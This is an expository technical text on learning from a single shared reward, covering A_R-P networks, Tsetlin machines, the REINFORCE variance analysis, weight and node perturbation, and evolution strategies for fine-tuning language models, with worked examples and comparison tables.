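Their smallest test used two units in a chain. Only the first received the input, a 0 or a 1, and only the second produced the network's output. Both units received a reward with probability 0.9 if the output matched the input and 0.1 if it did not, so the feedback was wrong one time in ten. The first unit could affect the output only through the second. Without cooperation, they could earn a reward only half the time.

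The task has two good solutions. Both units can copy their input, or both can invert it. If one copies and the other inverts, the answer is always wrong. This is the problem of the two matching switches again, except that a signal passes from one to the other. Barto and Anderson ran the test 100 times, and the network reached 98% of the best possible performance within 1,500 trials every time. Both units learned to copy in about half the runs and to invert in the rest.

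### The multiplexer and backpropagation

The second test, a multiplexer task, was much harder. A multiplexer has two binary address inputs and four binary data inputs. The address selects one data input, and the correct output is that input's value. No single unit of this kind can solve the task, and Anderson found that one learned the right answer for only about 40 of the 64 input patterns. The network therefore needed hidden units to detect useful combinations of inputs. Barto and Anderson used four hidden units and one output unit, with 39 weights in all. Every unit received a reward when the output was right and a penalty when it was wrong.

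In all 30 runs, the network reached 99% correct answers over 1,000 consecutive trials. This took 133,149 trials on average, or about 2,080 presentations of each pattern, and never more than 350,000 trials. The output unit had an advantage because it had only two possible outputs and the verdicts were never false. A penalty therefore meant that the other output was right, and the unit's learning rule used this fact. The hidden units could not infer their correct outputs this way, so for them the task did test learning from a shared reward.

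Backpropagation was then a new alternative. It calculates the error at the output and works backwards through the weights to find how each hidden unit contributed to it, so every weight gets its own correction. Anderson compared it with several other methods on the multiplexer. He tried a range of settings for each method, then ran each one 30 times for 300,000 trials. The averages of some of them are as follows:

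| Method for the hidden units | Errors in 300,000 trials | Patterns still wrong at the end, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1,962 | 0.00 |
| A_R-P with penalty prediction | 7,411 | 0.08 |
| A_R-P with large random steps for unused units | 10,695 | 0.01 |
| A_R-P | 15,725 | 0.01 |
| A_R-P with separate verdicts | 20,467 | 0.65 |
| Guided random search | 103,866 | 13.1 |
| Unguided random search | 115,062 | 17.0 |

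A_R-P made about eight times as many errors as backpropagation, but both found the solution reliably. Neither form of random search did, so the A_R-P network passed the test Minsky had set for Friedberg's machine.

The row for separate verdicts shows the effect of one form of finer credit. Each hidden unit received its own reward or penalty, depending on whether its output had pushed the output unit in the right direction. This helped for about the first 20,000 trials and then hindered learning. The difference over the whole run is within the statistical uncertainty, so the separate verdicts had no clear benefit or harm overall. Backpropagation, which also gives each unit its own correction, did far better. Unlike the separate verdicts, its corrections account for how strongly each unit affects the output, as well as in which direction.

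Anderson found that hidden units learn very slowly while their outgoing weights are near zero, because their outputs then have almost no effect on the reward. In a variant called penalty prediction, a unit with little influence learned to respond to the inputs on which the network was failing, and this roughly halved the errors. To find out why, he replaced the directed weight changes with equally large changes in random directions. This worked better than the original method but worse than penalty prediction, and he concluded that large steps probably help even when their direction is random.

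Penalties had to have a very small effect on learning. With λ at 0.004 or 0.008, the network solved the task reliably. At 0.016, it got about 19 of the 64 patterns wrong at the end, and at 0.032 it did no better than a single unit. Penalties already cause trouble for a single automaton, and hidden units also receive them for other units' mistakes.

In *Gradient Following Without Back-Propagation in Layered Networks* (1987), Barto and Michael Jordan adapted A_R-P to supervised learning. The network still receives only one number, but because the right answer is available, that number can depend on the size of the error. Mazzoni (1990) used a variant and found that a model of area 7a, a region of the monkey brain that helps locate objects, did not need backpropagation to develop realistic hidden units. In 1991, Mazzoni, Richard Andersen and Jordan reported that their network behaved much like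 one trained with backpropagation, and like neurons recorded in that region.

Learning from a shared reward was slow. Le Cun, Galland and Hinton wrote in *GEMINI* that methods that correlate random changes in the units with changes in reward are simple to build in hardware but much less efficient than backpropagation. When a network runs on a computer, its weights are available for the backward calculation, so there is little reason to give up that efficiency. A shared reward is still useful where the backward calculation is impossible.

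### Half-spaces and false labels

Every multiplexer verdict was correct, and in the two-unit test the errors had the same probability for every input. *A Team of Continuous-Action Learning Automata for Noise-Tolerant Learning of Half-Spaces* (Sastry, Nagendra and Manwani, 2010) considered errors that are more common for some examples than others.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A bank might multiply an applicant's income and debts each by a coefficient, add the results, and approve the loan if the total exceeds some threshold. The approved applicants form a half-space. The learner has to find the coefficients and the threshold from examples whose labels are sometimes wrong.

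Sastry, Nagendra and Manwani gave each coefficient of a classifier to a separate automaton, which can choose any number instead of picking from a short list. Each automaton draws its value from its own bell curve. All the automata receive the same reward, which depends on whether the resulting classifier agrees with the label. Each automaton compares this reward with the reward from using the centres of the curves. It moves its centre towards the value it drew if the drawn values did better, and away from that value if they did worse.

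They proved that, under some conditions on how the examples are distributed, the team learns the correct boundary as long as every label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong. That chance can vary between examples. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in clear cases and 40% in borderline ones. The right answer then matches the label 95% of the time in clear cases and 60% of the time in borderline ones, so in both it earns more reward on average than the wrong answer. A classifier that is always right therefore earns the highest average reward.

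These errors are systematic because they depend on a feature of the example. They do no lasting harm here, partly because the learner doesn't choose the examples and so can't make the errors more frequent, and partly because some half-space classifies every example correctly. If none did, the learner would have to misclassify some examples, and uneven errors could change which ones. It would tend to misclassify examples with 40% false labels, since doing so reduces its reward only slightly.

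### The Tsetlin machine

Friedberg's machine gave every instruction the same credit. The Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, also combines many small decisions into a logical program, but it gives different feedback to different parts. It learns to classify binary inputs using clauses such as "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0". Each clause votes when its conditions hold, half of them for a class and half against it, and the majority decides.

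Each clause has a separate Tsetlin automaton for every possible condition. The automaton keeps a counter and switches action when the counter crosses the middle. Its two actions are to include the condition in the clause or leave it out. With two input bits there are four possible conditions, so each clause has four automata.

Consider a clause that votes for the class. When an example belongs to the class, the clause receives Type I feedback, which makes it match such examples more often:

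- If all the clause's conditions hold, the automata for conditions that are true of the example move towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, where s is a setting greater than 1. Those for conditions that are false move towards exclusion with probability 1/s.
- If the clause does not match, all its automata move towards exclusion with probability 1/s, so that it becomes less demanding.

When an example does not belong to the class, the clause receives Type II feedback, which has an effect only if the clause wrongly matches the example. The automata for excluded conditions that are false for this example then move one step towards inclusion. Once one of these conditions is included, the clause no longer matches the example. Clauses that vote against the class instead receive Type II feedback when the example belongs to the class and Type I feedback when it does not.

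Suppose the task is to recognize inputs in which exactly one of two bits is 1, and a clause so far contains only "x1 is 1". The clause correctly matches the input 1, 0, so Type I feedback tends to add "x2 is 0". The clause also wrongly matches 1, 1, and Type II feedback then pushes towards adding "x2 is 0" too. Type II feedback pushes equally towards adding "x1 is 0", which would make the clause contradict itself. But Type I feedback gradually removes the conditions from a clause that never matches, so the clause can start again.

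The voting target, T, keeps the clauses from all learning the same pattern. When an example belongs to the class, each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is the number of votes for the class minus the number against, limited to between −T and T. With T = 10, the probability is 50% when the vote is tied, 10% when the class leads by eight votes, and zero when it leads by ten. Clauses therefore stop learning from examples that already have enough votes, so some of them can learn other patterns.

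Lei Jiao, Xuan Zhang, Granmo and Darshana Abeyrathna proved in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (2021) that the machine almost surely learns to recognize inputs with exactly one 1. The problem is small, but neither bit alone predicts the answer, so scoring each condition separately would fail. More recently, *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo and colleagues, 2025) tested a version for graph-structured data on product recommendations. With a noise ratio of 0.1, this version was about 90% accurate, compared with about 71% for a graph neural network. This is a single comparison with one competitor, and the machine's own designers chose it.

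The selective feedback also requires more information than a shared reward provides. The training procedure needs the correct class, the clauses that matched, and the outcome of the vote. A wrong label therefore misdirects feedback rather than just withholding it, sending Type I feedback to clauses that should receive Type II and vice versa.

### Dependence and the size of the steps

How much one learner can learn from a shared reward depends largely on whether its best choice changes with what the others do. Suppose there are N switches, each up half the time. If the chance of a reward equals the share of switches that are up, then turning one switch up raises that chance by 1/N, whatever the others do. If the reward comes only when all the switches are up, turning one up matters only when all the others are already up, which happens with probability 1/2^(N−1).

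| Number of switches | Gain when contributions add up | Gain when all must be up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 0.016 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

For two switches there is no difference, which is one reason a pair of A_R-P units could coordinate within 1,500 trials. The multiplexer lies between the extremes. Its output unit alone could get about 40 of the 64 patterns right, so a hidden unit could improve the results a little before the others had learned anything. Barto and Anderson recommend this arrangement, in which the inputs also connect directly to the output unit and the hidden units form a side network. Friedberg's tasks were closer to the last column.

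A team of automata also differs from Friedberg's machine in the size of its steps. The team makes every choice afresh on each trial. With 64 switches that are each up half the time, two successive trials differ in 32 positions on average. Once each switch is up 99% of the time, they differ in only about one. The search therefore begins with large steps and takes smaller ones as the team learns, while Friedberg's machine took small steps from the start. The changes in the probabilities, however, have to be small. When Anderson doubled the A_R-P step size from 1.6 to 3.2, the network went from solving the multiplexer reliably to getting about 12 patterns wrong.

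Dependence is also less of an obstacle once the other parts are competent. If all 64 switches must be up and the other 63 are each up 99% of the time, turning the last one up raises the chance of a reward by 0.53. Friedberg and his colleagues had started to use this effect when they primed their machine with useful instructions.

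## Why a shared reward can still move each parameter the right way

In the game with two automata, the first automaton's probability p of choosing A changed on average by a·p(1 − p)(1.1q − 0.4). The last factor is also the rate at which the pair's chance of a reward rises with p when q is fixed. The automaton therefore tended to improve the pair's results, although it received only the shared verdict and had no information about q. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed that the same is true of a family of learning rules, which it named REINFORCE.

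### Estimating a slope from one trial

Suppose a switch is up with probability p, and the average reward is R₁ when it is up and R₀ when it is down. The expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, which has slope R₁ − R₀ in p. The learner needs this slope but can't measure it in a single trial, because the switch is in only one position.

The shared reward still gives an estimate of the slope that is right on average. If r is the reward received, the estimate is r/p when the switch is up and −r/(1 − p) when it is down. The switch is up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, which cancels the divisions, so the estimates average R₁ − R₀, the difference between the average rewards with the switch up and down. Suppose p = 0.8, R₁ = 0.6 and R₀ = 0.5, and each reward is 0 or 1. A single estimate is then 1.25, −5 or 0, but the average is 0.8 × 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, which is the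 true slope.

The multipliers 1/p and −1/(1 − p) are the derivatives of ln p and ln(1 − p), the log-probabilities of the two positions. In general, a parameter's eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability of the choice made with respect to that parameter. It is positive if a higher value of the parameter would have made that choice more likely, and negative if it would have made it less likely. Williams's rule is

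change in parameter = step size × (reward − baseline) × eligibility,

where the baseline is an expected reward, such as an average of past rewards.

Most units adjust the weights on their inputs rather than p itself. The weighted sum of the inputs, s, is called the logit and sets p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The eligibility of the logit is y − p, where y is 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and the eligibility of a weight on input x is (y − p)x. The A_R-P unit's reward update also contains the factor y − p, so the unit follows the REINFORCE rule if it ignores penalties. The reward-inaction automaton also follows the rule, with a step size proportional to p(1 − p).

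### The proof

In a network without loops, let w be one weight of one unit, and let g(y) be the probability that the unit outputs y for its current input. Let R(y) be the average reward when the unit outputs y, taken over everything else that varies, including the other units' choices and any noise in the reward. The expected reward is the sum of g(y)R(y) over all possible outputs.

1. The weight can affect the reward only through the unit's output, so R(y) does not depend on w. The slope of the expected reward is therefore the sum of R(y) times the slope of g(y).
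2. The eligibility is the slope of ln g(y), which equals the slope of g(y) divided by g(y).
3. To find the average of reward × eligibility, we multiply each R(y) × eligibility by its probability g(y) and add up the results. The two factors of g(y) cancel, which leaves the sum in step 1.
4. A baseline b subtracts b times the sum of the slopes of g(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to zero, and the baseline has no effect on the average.

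This is true for each input, and w doesn't affect which inputs the unit receives, so it is also true on average over all inputs. If all the parameters have the same step size, their average change is the step size times the gradient of the expected reward. If the step sizes differ but are all positive, the average change is still in a direction that increases the expected reward.

The proof includes the other units' influence in R(y), which the unit never has to calculate because the rewards it receives are samples of it. *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (Bartlett and Baxter, 1999) proved a similar result for agents that receive a continuing stream of shared rewards. Each agent can behave as if the others didn't exist, and all their parameters together still follow the gradient of the average reward.

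They tested their rule on nine model neurons that had to distinguish the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. Eight hidden neurons received 60 measurements of each echo, and a ninth gave the answer. Every neuron received a 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong. Over 100 runs, the rule reliably reduced the training error to around 10%.

### How the eligibility assigns credit

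Two independent switches are enough to show what happens in individual trials. Each is up half the time, and the shared reward is the number of switches that are up. The table gives the update to the first switch's logit, with a step size of 1.

| First switch | Second switch | Reward | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Up | Down | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
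| Down | Up | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Down | Down | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average | | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In the third row, the first switch is down and the reward is due only to the second. Without a baseline, the update wrongly makes the first switch more likely to be down next time. Over many trials, larger updates in the other direction outweigh this error, because the reward is on average one point higher when the first switch is up.

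Both switches receive the same reward, but each multiplies it by its own eligibility. The product averages zero for a parameter whose variations are unrelated to the reward, a positive number for one whose variations help, and a negative number for one whose variations hurt. A weight whose input was zero has an eligibility of zero, so it doesn't change. If a unit had a 99% probability of choosing one of two actions, its logit changes by only 0.01 times the reward when it chooses that action, but by 0.99 times the reward when it chooses the other.

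### Choosing a baseline

The baseline in the table leaves the average update at 0.25 but cuts its variance from 5/16 to 1/16. It can also keep a unit from settling on the wrong action. Suppose a switch always gets a reward of 2 when up and 1 when down. Without a baseline, each trial makes the current position more likely, so the switch can settle on "down" by chance. With a baseline of 1.5, the reward for "down" is below the baseline, so every update makes "up" more likely. Williams reports that such baselines greatly sped up learning in extensive experiments, though his theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

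The average past reward is a natural baseline, but it doesn't minimize the variance. If a switch is up 90% of the time and earns 1 when up and 0 when down, the mean reward is 0.9. With that baseline, the update is 0.01 when the switch is up and 0.81 when it is down. With a baseline of 0.1, the update is 0.09 either way, so it has no variance. This better baseline is harder to estimate, and Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which it made learning only slightly faster.

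The baseline must not depend on the unit's own output in the current trial. If it equaled the current reward, for instance, the update would always be zero. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that including variables affected by the action in the baseline usually biases the estimate. In the chain of two units from the previous section, the second unit's baseline could use the first unit's output, but not the other way round, because the second output depends on the first.

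### The price of sharing

A correct average can still be hard to detect. Take n independent switches, each up half the time, with a shared reward equal to the number that are up and a baseline of n/2. Let z_i be +1/2 if switch i is up and −1/2 if it is down. The eligibility of the switch's logit is z_i, and the reward minus the baseline is the sum of all the z's. The update is therefore

z_i × (z_1 + … + z_n) = z_i² + z_i × (sum of the other z's).

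The first part is always 1/4. The second part averages zero, but its variance is 1/4 × (n − 1)/4, or (n − 1)/16. Averaging over N trials divides this variance by N, so after n − 1 trials the standard deviation falls to 1/4, the same size as the first part. At that point, the averaged update still has the wrong sign for about one switch in six. With four times as many trials, it has the wrong sign for about one in 40.

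If each switch instead received its own reward, 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", with a baseline of 1/2, its update would always be z_i² = 1/4. Without a baseline, the shared reward gives a much noisier update, with variance (n² + n − 1)/16.

| Number of choices | Separate rewards | Shared reward with baseline | Shared reward without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 trial | 9 trials | 109 trials |
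| 1,000 | 1 trial | 999 trials | about 1 million trials |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trial | about 1 million trials | about 1 trillion trials |

For the shared rewards, the table gives the number of trials after which the noise equals the signal. Separate rewards have no noise here, so one trial is enough.

Learning Minsky's million decisions would therefore take about a million games if their contributions were independent and added up. TD-Gammon played more games than that. The learner can take a small step after every game, but a single step helps very little because it is typically almost perpendicular to the gradient, at an angle of about 89.9 degrees.

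A cleverer rule than REINFORCE could not avoid most of this cost. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, considered n agents with two actions each, one worth 1 and the other 0, that receive only their average reward. This average has n + 1 possible values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, and a learner can't end up with more policies than there are records. But there are 2^n possible combinations of right actions. To guarantee a result within five percentage points of the best, any learner needs at least

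(0.32n − 1.4)/ln(n + 1)

trials in the worst case. For a million agents this is about 23,000. The argument is a more careful version of Newell's doubt about "win, lose or draw", and it applies however the learner uses its rewards.

Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one measure of traffic flow per day, and say that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the logarithm in their formula. The full formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years. If each light has its own reward and directly affects only a few others, the required number of days grows only with the logarithm of the number of lights.

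They also ran REINFORCE on a simulated ring of computers, where each computer was more likely to fail if a neighbour had failed. With a shared reward, the number of trials needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of computers. With rewards from each computer's neighbourhood, it stayed about the same for more than 100 computers. But local rewards don't guarantee the best joint policy, since an agent that learns from them can ignore the effects its actions have further away.

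### Reward noise and other units' choices

Suppose that the shared reward also contains a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of s², independent of the choices. This adds the error times z_i to the update and raises its variance by s²/4, to

(n − 1)/16 + s²/4 = (n − 1 + 4s²)/16.

Rater error with variance s² has the same effect on any one unit as a larger team making 4s² more fair choices, because each fair choice adds a variance of 1/4 to the total reward.

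An error with a standard deviation of 10 points therefore has the same effect as adding 400 switches. It raises the number of trials from 9 to 409 when there are 10 switches, but the same 400 extra trials hardly matter when there are a million. Measuring a reward more accurately thus helps less as more choices share it.

For the same reason, separate rewards can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. If each has its own random error with variance σ², the variance of the update is σ²/4. This is lower than with a perfectly accurate shared reward as long as σ² is below (n − 1)/4. With 101 switches, the error in each separate reward could have a standard deviation of almost five points, even though the switch changes the reward by only one point.

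A learner can also subtract the effect of the other choices if it knows what they were. In the example, the baseline for one switch could be 1/2 plus the number of other switches that are up, which makes every update 1/4 again. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) uses this idea to give each part of an action its own baseline. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* relates an agent's extra variance to how much the estimated value depends on the other agents' actions when its own action is fixed. Subtracting the effect of the other choices requires an estimate of that effect, and the choices must be independent in a given situation. The tokens of a response aren't independent, because each token affects the ones after it.

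### Limits of the guarantee

REINFORCE follows the local slope, so it can stop at a local optimum, as the two automata do when they settle on B. It can also lock onto a worse action by chance, as reward-inaction does. Williams found that some obvious reward functions had severe false maxima, and that A_R-P networks generally solved such tasks when REINFORCE did not. In other experiments, he rewarded the network for keeping its choices varied, which helped on some tasks.

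The proof also applies to the reward the learner actually receives, which may differ from the one its designer intended. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 1.5 points on average whenever the first switch is down. "Down" now earns half a point more than "up", so the average update to that switch changes from +0.25 to −0.125, and more trials make the learner more likely to choose the wrong position. The gradient depends only on the sensor's average error, so a sensor that is more erratic when the switch is down but still right on average leaves the gradient unchanged and only slows learning.

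Finally, a correct average is of little use if it depends on events that almost never happen. Suppose 20 fair switches earn a reward of 1 only when all of them are up. Without a baseline, nothing changes until the first success, which takes about a million trials on average. The noise equals the signal after 2²⁰ − 1 trials, so 20 choices that depend on each other like this need about as many trials as a million choices whose effects add up. Learning takes far fewer trials if most of the switches are already usually up, as in the earlier example of 64 switches.

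### What backpropagation adds

In these examples, every unit chooses randomly, which adds noise for the others. Williams points out that such units learn without using the information in the network's connections about how one unit affects another. Backpropagation uses this information, but it requires deterministic hidden units, so that the only random choice is at the output. The log-probability of that choice is then a known function of every weight, and the chain rule gives each weight's eligibility.

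For example, suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, which simply passes on the result. The hidden unit's output, 0.5, then passes through a weight of −2 to the output unit. The logit is −1, so the probability of a 1 is about 0.27. If the output is a 1, y − p is 0.73, and the eligibilities are as follows:

- For the second weight, 0.73 times its input of 0.5, or about 0.37.
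- For the first weight, 0.73 times the second weight of −2 times the input of 1, or about −1.46.

The hidden unit suppresses the output, so reducing its activity makes a 1 more likely. If the reward is above the baseline, the first weight should therefore go down. A network of random units would have to find this direction by trial and error, but backpropagation calculates it from the weights.

Backpropagation can pass through some random choices too. If a unit's output is a mean plus random noise, a small increase in the mean raises the output by the same amount. A token, or an output that must be 0 or 1, can't change gradually, so the final choice still needs the REINFORCE rule.

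A language model's response is a series of such choices, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Williams proved that the rule still works when one reward follows a series of choices, provided that each parameter's eligibilities are summed over all of them. Backpropagation can calculate these sums for hundreds of billions of parameters. A 500-token response still contains only 500 random choices. If every parameter were a separate random switch, the learning signal for each would include noise from hundreds of billions of others.

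A parameter that affects many choices can learn even faster. Suppose one parameter raises the logits of all n fair switches equally. Its update is the squared difference between the reward and n/2. This update has mean n/4 and variance n(n − 1)/8, so the noise equals the signal after about two trials, however large n is. A parameter that should raise some logits and lower others doesn't have this advantage.

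Backpropagation assigns structural credit exactly, but only for the log-probability of the response. It can't determine which tokens earned the reward, because there is no known formula relating the tokens to the rater's verdict. Williams found that learning was especially slow when a single reward came at the end of a series of steps, and attributed this to the way the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

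## Learning by perturbing the parameters themselves

The units in Williams's networks made random choices, and each parameter's eligibility measured its influence on those choices. A simpler method changes the parameters themselves at random. The learner adjusts every weight slightly and checks the score. If the score rises, it moves the weights in the direction it tried, and if the score falls, it moves them the other way. This method uses no derivatives, and its only feedback is a single global reward.

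### Four update rules

Weight perturbation adds an independent random number ψ_i to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². If R is the score before the perturbation and R′ the score with it, the rule is

change in weight i = (η/σ²) × (R′ − R) × ψ_i,

where η is the step size. Suppose a network has two weights. Each unit added to the first raises the score by 3, and each unit added to the second lowers it by 1. A perturbation of +0.01 and +0.02 then raises the score by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the rule increases both weights, which is wrong for the second. But ψ₁ and ψ₂ are independent, so their product averages zero. The average of (3ψ₁ − ψ₂)ψ₁ is therefore 3σ², the average of (3ψ₁ − ψ₂)ψ₂ is −σ², and the average update is η times the true slopes, 3 and −1. As with the switches that share a reward, each weight gets its own contribution plus noise from all the others.

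Node perturbation adds noise to the weighted sum that enters each unit. If ξ_i is the noise on unit i, and x_j is the input that a weight carries to that unit, the rule is

change in weight = (η/σ²) × (R′ − R) × ξ_i × x_j.

For a unit with 1,000 inputs, perturbing the weighted sum of the inputs takes one random number, while perturbing the weights takes 1,000. Once the learner has found that a larger sum would help, it can use the inputs to calculate how much changing each weight would change the sum.

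Simultaneous perturbation, which James Spall published in 1992, compares two opposite perturbations. A coin toss sets each Δ_i to +1 or −1, c is a small number, θ stands for all the parameters together, and

estimated slope for parameter i = [R(θ + cΔ) − R(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔ_i).

Measuring each slope separately this way would take two trials per parameter. Spall's method takes only two trials in total, but its estimates are much noisier.

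Evolution strategies (ES) try a whole population of K perturbations before each update. In the version in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the rule is

θ ← θ + α × (1/K) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Kε_K),

where α is the step size and each ε_k is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, from a bell curve with variance 1. Z_k is the score of the model with parameters θ + σε_k, minus the population's mean score and divided by its standard deviation. This is close to the REINFORCE rule, with the entire set of parameters as the random choice and the population mean as the baseline.

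### The cost of more weights

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much slower perturbation is than following the true gradient. Their network had N inputs, M outputs, MN weights and no hidden units. It learned to match the outputs of a second network of the same shape, with a new random input at each step. The table gives the largest share of the remaining error that each method can remove per step in a large network.

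| Method | Random numbers per step | Share of error removed | With 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | none | 1/N | 1/20 |
| Node perturbation | M | 1/(MN) | 1/500 |
| Weight perturbation | MN | 1/(MN²) | 1/10,000 |

Even following the true gradient takes about N steps, because each input shows the error in only one direction. Node perturbation is slower by a factor of M, and weight perturbation by a further factor of N. Simulations agreed with these figures rather than with an earlier analysis, which had put the slowdown at only the square root of the number of random numbers.

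The slowdown comes from the step size. The noise in a weight-perturbation update is typically √(MN) times as long as the signal, so large steps make the error grow. With steps small enough for weight perturbation, all three methods learn equally fast, because small movements at right angles to the gradient hardly affect the error. Werfel and colleagues also tried a network with a hidden layer and ten units per layer. All three methods matched at a step size of 0.0004, but weight perturbation failed at 0.004 and node perturbation failed at 0.04.

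Changing one weight at a time would allow larger steps, but each weight would have to be changed in turn. The 2005 journal version of the paper reports that changing them all together is faster, by a factor that doesn't depend on network size.

Werfel and colleagues analysed a kind of worst case, in which every direction matters equally, and they expected perturbation to work better on problems with fewer effective dimensions. The results above therefore may not rule it out for a model with billions of weights.

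### Tasks that extend in time

A songbird that learns from how its whole song turned out gets one result for many time steps. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, analysed a network that repeats one sequence of T time steps and receives a single error score at the end. Node perturbation needs new noise at every step, because with constant noise it could improve only the average of each unit's input over time. It draws M × T random numbers per trial and sums ξ_i × x_j over the steps to get each weight's eligibility. Weight perturbation draws MN numbers once per trial, however long the trial lasts.

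They also allowed for inputs that vary together. If 100 input neurons only ever fire in combinations of ten basic patterns, just ten directions per output affect the result. With N_eff such patterns, weight and node perturbation can both remove at most

1/(M × N_eff + 2)

of the excess error per trial. In one example, with 100 inputs, 10 outputs and 50 patterns, this is one part in 502, although the network has 1,000 weights. Longer trials left node perturbation with a larger final error but made no difference to weight perturbation.

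Node perturbation, like REINFORCE, doesn't change a weight whose input is always zero. Weight perturbation doesn't distinguish relevant weights from irrelevant ones, so it keeps changing all of them at random.

Weight perturbation still trailed gradient descent on ordinary classification. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites a result of Züge and colleagues for a network with about 79,000 weights trained to recognize handwritten digits. After 50,000 updates, the network reached 92.3% accuracy with weight perturbation and 97.7% with gradient descent.

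### Evolution strategies on language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adapted simultaneous perturbation to language models. Its method, MeZO, uses two forward passes per update and no backward pass. MeZO matched fine-tuning with backpropagation on several tasks while using as little as a twelfth of the memory. This was surprising because classical theory predicted that the method would be catastrophically slow.

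Qiu and colleagues then used ES to train every parameter of models with up to eight billion parameters. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They used a population of 30, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with a few million parameters. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, the two usual reinforcement learning methods for language models, and gave every method the same number of question evaluations. ES scored highest on all seven models, and usually needed less than 20% of the evaluations to match the other methods' results.

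Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of these models with a different GRPO implementation. This time GRPO scored higher on Countdown, and also on five of six other tests, where its lead was 0.3 to 4.1 points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the two methods about equal on a newer model. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent, using the better of PPO and GRPO where a study tried both.

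| Study | Model | PPO or GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.5 | 75.1 |

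On the small Llama model, ES scores nearly the same in both studies, while GRPO scores two and a half times as high in the second study as in the first. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's score nearly quadruples. Much of the original advantage of ES therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. The gap between ES and GRPO on the small Llama model is 22 points, which doesn't fit Abdi and colleagues' summary that ES comes within three or four points of GRPO.

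The claim that ES needs fewer samples also looks doubtful. In the study by Hoy and colleagues, ES generated 600,000 responses, with 30 perturbed models each answering 200 questions in each of 100 iterations. GRPO generated 32,000, with eight responses per question over 20 passes through the same questions. ES skips the backward pass, but even if training on a response makes GRPO use four times as much computation for it, ES still used nearly five times as much in total, assuming responses of similar length. With 300 iterations, which tripled its computation, ES beat GRPO on all four of their tasks.

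ES can still be faster in practice because the perturbed models can run in parallel. Ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every weight of every perturbed model, which is slow on graphics processors (GPUs). EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), builds the noise for a matrix of weights from two short lists, A and B. In the simplest version, the noise on the weight in row i and column j is A_i × B_j. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training about a hundred times faster with many perturbed models. EGGROLL also loses little accuracy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for small perturbations it adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width. Given the same training time, their own version, which needs one trial per perturbation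 instead of two, did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests and never significantly worse.

Sarkar and colleagues trained RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with EGGROLL and with GRPO, using the same GPU for the same time. EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. The choice of model helped EGGROLL, because RWKV needs little memory per response and EGGROLL could run 1,024 responses at once, while GRPO could run only 64. On Qwen models, which need more memory per response, the two methods performed similarly. With 32 GPUs and 12 hours, EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition. There is no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory.

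### Few directions may matter

If a model has d parameters and the score changes linearly with each, the noise in an ES update with a population of K is about √(d/K) times as long as the signal. For four billion parameters and a population of 30, the ratio is about 11,500. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports a similar ratio, with 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every unit in the direction of improvement.

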